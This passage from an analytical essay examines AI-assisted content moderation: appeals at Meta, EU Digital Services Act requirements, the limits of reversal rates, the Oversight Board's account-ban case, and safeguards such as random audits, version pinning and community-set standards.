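The first row offers no real appeal. The second would be an excellent system, but models from different companies often make similar errors, so the third is more realistic. Even there, review by a second model restores nearly 6 million acceptable posts, along with 98,000 violations. For routine disputes, review by a different model is clearly better than none, and it can take only seconds.

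An appeal to the same model can still be useful if it supplies new information. A model given only the comment about agreeing may flag it, then change its verdict for a good reason when given the earlier comment about bus fares. In its decision on disabled accounts, the Oversight Board similarly objects to appeals that run the same inputs through the same automated process, and recommends letting users submit written reasons.

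Appeals that rely on written reasons will favor people who write fluently in a language the model handles well. Abusive users will learn which explanations succeed, and anybody can claim that a threat was satire. Letting a model restore accounts also gives attackers a new target. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers exploited Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

A human reviewer can ask questions that the prompt didn't anticipate and notice when the rule itself is causing the trouble. But a reviewer who sees the model's verdict and a persuasive explanation, and has a minute to decide, may simply agree. Human review also takes a lot of time. If one in ten of the 19.7 million flags were appealed, and a reviewer handled one appeal a minute for seven hours a day, the work would take about 4,700 working days. If the billion posts arrived every day, the platform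 would need about 4,700 people working daily on appeals alone.

These figures support dividing appeals between models and people. A model could quickly restore a post when the new information makes the mistake obvious, and pass any appeal it would reject to a person. Only a person could then reject an appeal, and reviewers would spend their time on the cases where judgement is most likely to matter.

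### Who decides appeals at Meta?

Reports differ on how much power Meta gives AI over appeals. Constantin writes that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to handle appeals as well as bans. Meta's own statement from the same month lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks that people keep. Its general announcement is slightly weaker, saying that people will play a key role in such decisions.

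These accounts may contradict each other less than they seem to, because a model could reject an appeal first and a person could decide only the cases that go further. That doesn't fit Ault's or Hanson's case, though. Meta told both of them that they couldn't ask for another review, so their first appeal was also their last, and under Meta's policy a person should have decided it.

Ault's rejection came so fast that it was probably automated, but someone could have glanced at her file and closed it. Hanson waited a week, but that doesn't prove a person read her appeal. Many other users told the Oversight Board they believed no human was involved in their appeals. The Board treats these reports as anecdotal, and users can't see who or what made the decision.

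Meta's promise that people make the final decision also covers only disabled accounts, and outsiders haven't verified it. For single posts, such as comments, Meta says that users can still appeal but doesn't say who decides.

Meta can provide prompt human review when it has to. During Brazil's presidential election in October, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting its reach, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta denied favouring either side and blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that Meta told the court a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Providing this for two campaigns is easier than providing it for every user, and no court oversees an ordinary user's case.

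### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, turns several elements of a fair appeal into legal duties.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or demote content, cut off payments or suspend an account. The service must set out the facts it relied on, the law or contract term it applied and why the content broke it. It must also disclose any use of automated means and explain how the user can challenge the decision.

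Article 20 requires online platforms to run a free complaints system and to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can also use it if the platform leaves the post up. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means", so a model alone can't decide an appeal. The article doesn't define how much the supervisor must do, and a platform might argue that approving a long list of a model's recommendations counts as supervision.

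Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The service is free for users or costs a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's charges if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Platforms must cooperate in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement, so a user who wins may still have to go to court if the platform refuses to comply.

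These rules protect Hanson because she lives in Portugal. Meta told her she couldn't request another review, but that could only have been true of Meta's own process, because she could have gone to an outside body. Ault, in Canada, had no such right.

The woman who agreed with the previous comment on the news site could be entitled to a reason for the removal of her comment but not to an appeal. Article 17, which requires the reason, covers hosting services of any size. Articles 20 and 21, which provide for appeals, apply only to online platforms and not to small companies. The Act's preamble suggests that a newspaper's comment section may not count as an online platform, because it is a minor addition to the news.

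In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the Digital Services Act, partly because their appeals didn't seem to let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Meta, which owns both platforms, can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

### Why reversal rates don't measure error

The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The share of reversed decisions can differ greatly from the moderation system's error rate.

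The share of appeals that succeed can be much higher than the share of removals that are mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and 10,000 users appeal. Of these appeals, 6,000 concern acceptable posts. Careful reviewers restore 4,800 of those posts, along with 200 that did break the rules. The reversal rate is then 50%, five times the 10% error rate.

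If the platform then replaces these reviewers with a model that repeats most of the original verdicts, it might restore only 500 posts. The reversal rate would fall to 5%, even though just as many of the original removals were wrong. A low reversal rate can therefore mean either that the platform makes few mistakes or that its appeal process leaves most of them uncorrected.

The New York Times raised five banned accounts with Meta, which said that two of the bans were mistakes and two others affected people who had been hacked. This doesn't contradict Meta's estimate that about nine in ten removals are correct. The estimate covers posts rather than accounts, and journalists look for people who seem to have been treated unfairly, so we shouldn't expect their cases to be typical.

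Appeal counts also leave out some users. Meta doesn't allow appeals where it sees extreme safety concerns, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* on hateful conduct, and it restores some content after finding the mistake itself. Other users give up, don't know that they can appeal, or lose interest once the news they commented on is old. Users who go to outside dispute bodies are an even more selective group, because they have usually persisted after losing once.

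A random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed, gives a much better estimate of wrongful removals than reversal rates do. Meta's precision figure comes from such samples. Reversal rates show only what happens to people who appeal. They are most useful when a platform breaks them down by rule and language and reports whether a person or a model made the decision.

### The Oversight Board's first decision on a disabled account

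In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which rules mostly on individual pieces of content, decided its first case about a permanently disabled account. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized how Meta handles accounts, including its treatment of the victim. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew, and the Board observed that someone without such connections would have had no recourse.

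Meta counts most violations as strikes, which expire after a year, and disables an account when its strikes reach a threshold. For the most serious violations, it can disable the account immediately. The Board found the difference between these two processes hard to follow and some of the published rules contradictory. For example, the number of strikes that can lead to a 30-day restriction on creating content is five on one page and ten on another.

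On Instagram, Meta also has no effective penalty between a warning and a permanent ban. It can stop users from broadcasting live, but only those with more than 1,000 followers can do that anyway. It had blocked the user in this case from broadcasting ten times, but he could still post. The Board suggested temporarily preventing such users from posting, which would give them a reason to change before they lost their accounts. Milder penalties would also make a model's mistakes less harmful.

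On appeals, the Board wants users to be able to see the reasons for a ban after they lose access, explain themselves in writing and learn what part automation played. It asks companies to prioritize human review in edge cases, especially where one violation is enough to close an account. This request is weaker than Article 20(6), which requires human supervision of every complaint, but it would apply worldwide if Meta adopted it.

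Meta doesn't have to act on the Board's proposals. The case was a trial of the Board's wider role, so the decision contains principles but no formal recommendations, though the Board expects to make recommendations in later account cases. Meta welcomed the decision and said it would review the proposals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

Meta also chose the case, and the case of a man who threatened a journalist is a poor test of how the company treats people it bans by mistake. The digital-rights organisation SMEX (2026) complained that the Board's call for comments described the posts too vaguely for anyone to judge whether the ban was justified. The Board later explained that it had withheld some details to protect the journalist.

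More than 750 people and organisations submitted comments that met the Board's terms. Most were users writing about their own bans. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it, and others said hackers had used their accounts. The Board can't hear any of these complaints as appeals under its current charter.

The Oversight Board's influence comes from changing Meta's policies rather than from deciding individual cases. Meta reports that by the end of 2025 it had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations and committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could. A promise to explore a recommendation is easy to keep, but a single change to the appeals process could help more people than the Board could hear one at a time.

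## Which safeguards would make the delegation more legitimate, and what do they cost?

A better appeals process at Meta would help people only after the company had punished them. Other safeguards work earlier, such as testing a model before release or publishing its instructions. Most of them aim to reduce mistakes, but for some posts people can't agree on what counts as a mistake.

### Why accuracy is not enough

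Most research on moderation with language models measures accuracy, which requires a correct answer for each post. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, objects that some posts have no agreed answer. In the 20 years to June 2024, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases, and at least one justice dissented in 26 of them. Facebook has used panels of three reviewers to check its moderators' decisions, but for posts with no agreed answer, a panel's majority shows only which view is more common on the panel.

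Huang would judge moderation by its legitimacy, meaning whether the people it affects have good reason to accept how a platform uses its power. Unlike a government, a platform has no constitution or election to justify its authority, so its claim to obedience rests on how it treats people. When the answer is clear, Huang thinks users should get a fast, correct decision, and the platform should publish how its system performs. When the answer is disputed, users should get reasons that respond to their arguments and a chance to take part.

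In one of Huang's examples, Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", because its rules prohibited negative remarks about a person's character. The Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed the rules, but overturned it because it conflicted with Facebook's stated values and with human-rights law. An accuracy test based on Facebook's rules would have missed this conflict and counted the removal as correct.

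Legitimacy is also a flawed target, because a platform can fake it. Huang cites evidence that users find models' explanations convincing, and suggests that models could also explain decisions made by people or older software. But a model's explanation may not describe what caused the verdict, and a persuasive one could lead users to accept a decision they ought to dispute. User satisfaction would therefore be poor evidence of legitimacy. Accuracy also still matters a great deal to someone a platform has wrongly accused of fraud.

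### Who decides which cases are hard?

Huang calls a case hard if it meets any of four conditions:

- The facts or context are unclear. "William is such a Cheesehead" may be a fond remark about a Green Bay Packers fan, but a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur.
- The rule is vague. The Oversight Board criticised Facebook for banning "support" and "praise" of dangerous people without giving examples of either.
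- Two rules or values conflict, as when a famous news photograph shows a naked child.
- Following the rule would defeat its purpose or violate a more important principle, as with the "cowardly bot".

No platform can have an expert check every post for these conditions, so Huang suggests that models do the sorting. An operator could treat a case as hard if the model's probability is close to the threshold, if its answer changes when the operator repeats the question, or if a human moderator disagrees with it.

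These methods work well when the model is uncertain about a post, but not when it misclassifies one with high confidence. A model that has learned to associate African American English with hostility might give "I ain't bothering nobody" a score of 0.97. The operator would treat the post as an easy case, and no person would see it. Adding a second model may not help, because models often make the same mistakes.

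The sorting also determines how much the platform spends, which gives the platform a strong financial reason to classify cases as easy. Suppose a model flags a million posts a day and the platform sends 5% of them to people. Ordinary moderators take about 10 to 30 seconds per post, according to Huang. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 50,000 posts would require about 60 people working seven hours a day. At ten minutes each, which is not long for a dispute about satire, it would require about 1,190.

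The model's confidence shouldn't be the only test of which cases go to people. Policy writers could name some categories that always do, such as possible reclaimed slurs, which a keyword list can find easily. A new fact from a user could also turn an easy case into a hard one. The platform could have people check a random sample of the "easy" verdicts, which would reveal mistakes the model made with high confidence and the other methods missed.

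### What disputed cases can and cannot reveal

The photograph in Huang's example is "Napalm Girl", which shows a child fleeing an attack during the Vietnam War. Facebook removed it under its ban on child nudity. After an outcry, it restored the photograph because of its historical importance, and soon afterwards said it would leave up more newsworthy images that broke its rules. The people who wrote the nudity rule hadn't thought of this case, though they presumably didn't object to war photography, and the dispute made them improve the rule.

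A model could have removed every copy of the photograph within seconds and given a fluent explanation, but the rule would have stayed the same unless the objections reached the people who wrote it. Referring disputes to policy writers takes expert time and favours cases that become famous.

Reviewing disputes one at a time rarely exposes faults in the system itself, because many of the important decisions come earlier, when a company chooses a threshold or decides which languages get reviewers. In 2022 the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that debates about moderation concentrate too much on single posts, as if a platform were a court. Douek wanted regulators to examine how companies design and run the whole system.

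Huang extends this idea to what he calls system accuracy, which includes consistency and how errors fall on different groups. Someone who compares 500 removals may notice that many of them contain identity words, a pattern they couldn't see from a single appeal about "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment".

Systemic review doesn't give anyone their comment back, so it can't replace appeals. It also depends on evidence that the company usually collects itself.

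### Publishing the policy, model version and threshold

A site could publish the policy text it gives its model, the exact version of the model and the score at which it removes a comment. The policy would give users fair warning, and they could check the version to see when the standard might have changed.

Perspective's scores depend on which version is used. Hartmann and colleagues report that the rescoring that roughly halved the number of "toxic" test prompts also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. One developer's model could therefore have looked safer than another's because the two were tested at different times. Jigsaw had a good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and code words change, but users couldn't tell which results were comparable.

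Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A long comment with an insult in its last line could get a low score, and the site's operators would have had no reason to suspect the cause.

The services that might replace it have similar problems. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name ending in "latest", so the company can change the model without changing the name. Operators can keep a fixed copy of an open guard model, but Hartmann and colleagues find that people track prompts no more carefully than they tracked models.

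Publishing a policy takes almost no work. Keeping a fixed version of the model is more of a burden, because the model's knowledge of slang becomes outdated and the operator has to repeat its tests before each upgrade.

Openness also helps people evade the rules. Someone with access to the model and its threshold of 0.7 could reword an insult until it scored 0.69. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video that celebrates the Holocaust and uses a juice-box emoji as code for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". If a platform published its list of such codes, users would quickly invent new ones.

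A reasonable compromise is to publish the policy and the date of every model change, but show thresholds and code words only to auditors. Ordinary users need to know what the policy forbids, while the exact thresholds are more useful to people who want to stay just below them.

### Testing before release and auditing afterwards

Testing a model on dialects and languages before release could keep it from wrongly removing far more posts from some groups than from others. The known failures are large enough for even a modest test to catch. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time.

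The main expense is hiring people who know the language well. EFF points to research on Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili which found that labelled data contained mistakes, partly because developers had hired few annotators who spoke those languages. A bad model could pass a test that used those labels.

A failed test must also have consequences. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that EFF supports, say companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality of the process. This is sensible, but it lets each company decide how high is sufficient. Delaying a model in one language may also leave speakers of that language with an older, worse system.

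After release, random audits can find mistakes that nobody appealed. To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $e$, 19 times out of 20, an auditor needs a sample of about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

If about 10% of removals are wrong and the auditor wants a margin of error of one percentage point, the audit needs a sample of about 3,460 removals. The required sample hardly depends on the platform's size. If two people each spend a minute on every item, the audit takes about 115 hours of their combined time.

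Checking fairness between groups takes much more work. Separate estimates for 20 languages under each of 10 rules would need 200 such samples and about 23,000 hours. Accepting a margin of error of three points would reduce this to about 2,600 hours, which a large company could easily manage. A gap as large as those for Hindi or Arabic would still be obvious.

Random audits probably do the most good of these safeguards for the effort they take. They must also sample posts that stayed up, or they will miss unpunished abuse. The company has to keep copies of what it removes, which creates a privacy risk but can also preserve evidence of serious crimes. EFF quotes a Human Rights Watch warning that nobody knows how much of this evidence disappears when platforms delete violent videos.

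For hard cases, auditors could report how often they disagreed, and about what. They shouldn't force every verdict into "right" or "wrong". Hartmann and colleagues similarly propose that a classifier's scores should reflect how much people agree about a text rather than the model's confidence.

### Outside access and the lesson of Perspective

A company that designs, runs and grades its own system can hide the system's faults or fail to notice them. Outside researchers found that Perspective flagged African American English too often, but Jigsaw hadn't documented enough for them to tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

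Some researchers also made the problem worse by using Perspective both to label training data and to grade the models trained on those labels. A model that copied Perspective's mistakes would score well for them. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a measuring tool must therefore be independent of the systems it measures.

They list ten requirements for a replacement. These include a fixed version for every result, a clear statement of what the tool measures, separate results for each language, and funding that doesn't depend on one organisation. They found no available classifier that met even the first two.

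Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and annotation guidelines, or to pass the project to a group that can maintain it. There is a precedent for saving a tool this way when its owner loses interest. Meta started Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, and handed it to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so that researchers can still study it after it closes.

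Outside access creates privacy risks. A tool that considers who is speaking and who is the target needs personal data about both, often from the groups that a leak would harm most. Hartmann and colleagues released scores and record numbers but not the texts, partly for this reason. Long-term funding is also difficult, because research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance.

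Openness can damage a company by making it look worse than competitors that share nothing. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published more than its competitors did. This is a good argument for requiring every large provider to give access rather than relying on volunteers.

Confidential access keeps information from evaders and competitors. The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will draw on that access for a report on moderation with language models. In October 2026 the Board also asked the public how companies should test and audit such systems, and when they should send cases to people. Readers will have to trust the Board about anything it saw but can't publish.

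### Which affected groups should a platform consult?

The people who write and test a model's standards are often not the people who are subject to them. Wisniak says that most people who test models for unsafe behaviour are technical experts from well-off backgrounds. Consulting affected groups can provide knowledge that these experts lack, such as how a community uses a slur.

Consulting the people affected by moderation takes time. In *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Wisniak about a year-long project with the chat platform Discord that asked a wide range of people, including children and teenagers, how software should respond to the harassment of teens. There is still little evidence on whether such consultation reduces mistakes, but a company can learn from it which mistakes matter most to people.

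Affected groups may also want different things. CyberWell worries that models will miss antisemitism disguised by humour, disclaimers or code words, and wants platforms to enforce their rules consistently against accounts with many followers. Wisniak is concerned that platforms wrongly treat pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content. Both concerns can be valid, but a platform that lowers its threshold for removing posts to catch more coded antisemitism will probably also remove more harmless posts about Israel and the Palestinians.

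After consulting these groups, the platform still has to decide which error is worse, and it should at least record where they disagreed so that an average doesn't hide a minority's objections.

### What civil-society groups propose

Wisniak's report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), EFF's two-part series and the Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) all recommend safeguards of this kind. The Global Network Initiative's post summarises a discussion among its members, who include technology companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors.

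| | Wisniak, for ECNL | EFF | Global Network Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of models | Assist moderators and explain decisions; leave final decisions to people | Help moderators, not replace them | Essential at large scale, but weak on nuance and intent |
| Appeals | Required by law | Decided promptly by human moderators | "Meaningful user recourse" |
| Checks | Human-rights impact assessments before release and throughout use | Regular bias audits, including of outside suppliers | Continuous monitoring, independent evaluation and published error rates |
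| Advice to lawmakers | Require human oversight and disclosure, but not AI moderation | Don't require automation or dictate designs that favour certain speech | Oversee systems rather than dictate what stays up |

The proposals overlap considerably but differ in how much they would put into law. Wisniak wants legislators to require human oversight and impact assessments, while EFF mostly tells them what to avoid. In 2020, EFF asked platforms to treat their pandemic automation as temporary. In its 2026 series, it accepts that automation is permanent and discusses the conditions under which companies should use it.

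The Global Network Initiative warns that a government could quietly influence a company's policy by supplying standards that the company then builds into its system. The flexibility that lets the company correct its policy quickly also makes this possible, and the risk applies to several of the safeguards. If a regulator had to approve every prompt, for example, the public might be better protected from careless companies but less protected from the government. Requiring companies to publish error rates is safer, because a regulator can enforce it without choosing which opinions stay up.

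Wisniak gives the most attention to dependence on one supplier, and advises platforms to use several models, negotiate the right to audit them, and keep backup procedures and enough human moderators. Perspective's closure supports this advice. Following it means paying for people and systems that a platform may not need on an ordinary day.

None of the three papers estimates what its proposals would cost, and money may be the main obstacle. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. They largely agreed on what good moderation requires, including consistency, attention to context and accountability. Blackwell argues that companies fail to provide it partly because of exploitative labour practices and chronic underinvestment in safety.

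### Would more human review make things better?

Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies before he worked at OpenAI, thinks people are bad at moderating content. In a talk reproduced in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), he argues that most moderation failures come from errors in applying rules rather than from choosing the wrong values.

Willner asked twelve Facebook employees to decide independently which images to report as child sexual abuse. They had done this work for a year but agreed only about 40% of the time. When Facebook outsourced nudity reviews to India, moderators who had been told to remove anything "sexually explicit" took down photos of people kissing and holding hands.

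Willner argues that models would make moderation easier to steer. Human moderators can't use a hundred-page policy while making a thousand decisions a day, so policy writers must keep the rules short. A model can use the long version, and its operator can test new wording immediately. Moderators also leave quickly, after about nine months on average in Airbnb's outsourced safety teams, so the mix of biases on a team keeps changing. A model's biases stay the same long enough for engineers to study and correct them.

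This is a strong reason not to assume that human review is fair. But a commercial model's biases stay the same only if the supplier doesn't change the model, which is another reason to use a fixed version. Steering also works only if the model follows the new instructions, and some models kept flagging texts after researchers deleted the relevant rule. Iyer records Willner's claim that GPT-4 matched more than 90% of his decisions. That is impressive compared with his colleagues' 40%, but the two figures come from different tasks, and a model can agree with one expert without applying a fair standard.

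A system that is easy to steer is also useful to people with bad aims. Willner warns that models will help with censorship and surveillance, and that legislators may try to dictate moderation prompts. He expects more fights over values, because the choice of values will matter more once platforms can apply them reliably.

Willner also raises an objection to sending hate speech to reviewers who understand its context. The best-informed reviewers often belong to the group under attack, so the platform would be asking them to read abuse of people like themselves all day. He compares improving moderators' working conditions to giving workers better radiation suits when a robot could do the job.

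Wisniak doubts that platforms adopt models for their moderators' sake, and suspects that the real aim is to replace moderators and save money. If platforms cared about moderators, she argues, they would hire more of them, pay them better and involve them in designing the tools. She may be right, but models adopted to save money could still spare people from watching videos of torture.

The two positions are compatible for much of the work. Models could handle most graphic material, where the rules are clearer, while well-paid people with limited hours judge satire, quotation and political insults. Racist abuse is the hardest to assign, because it is often both contested and painful to read. Reviewing it will harm some people, but a model left to do the work will wrongly remove some posts that a person would have kept.

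### Letting communities and users set their own standards

Global platforms mostly use one set of rules because running many is too cumbersome. Willner thinks models could make it practical for a country, a forum or even a single user to have a separate policy. A forum for Black women could explain how its members use certain words, and a user could hide gory pictures that others want to see. This would reduce the harm from many venues sharing one standard and give users a say in the rules that apply to them.

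Communities would have to write and test their policies, which takes time that volunteers may not have. A written policy may also not be enough. When models were given definitions of reclaimed slurs, some changed their explanations more than their decisions. Communities could also build their own models. Wisniak sees promise in groups such as Masakhane and Lelapa AI, which develop language technology for African languages. Their smaller models perform comparably to larger ones at tasks such as translation, but this may not hold for moderation.

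Local standards can also allow abuse. A forum's members might happily accept a rule that treats mocking a disabled teenager as humour, though the teenager isn't a member and had no say in it. A personal filter would hide the posts from the teenager, but classmates could still read them. National standards are riskier still, because a government that punishes criticism could insist that the local policy prohibit criticism too.

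Platforms therefore need some rules that no community can waive, such as bans on threats and on publishing someone's home address. Above that minimum, communities could choose how much swearing, mockery or political argument to allow. They will disagree about where the minimum should be, but if it covered only harm to outsiders, each forum's users would decide most questions of taste.

Personal filters also create a privacy problem. Someone who asks to hide posts about miscarriage or suicide reveals something private to the platform. A small model on the user's phone could apply the filter without sending that request to anyone, though it might make more mistakes than a larger model on the company's servers.
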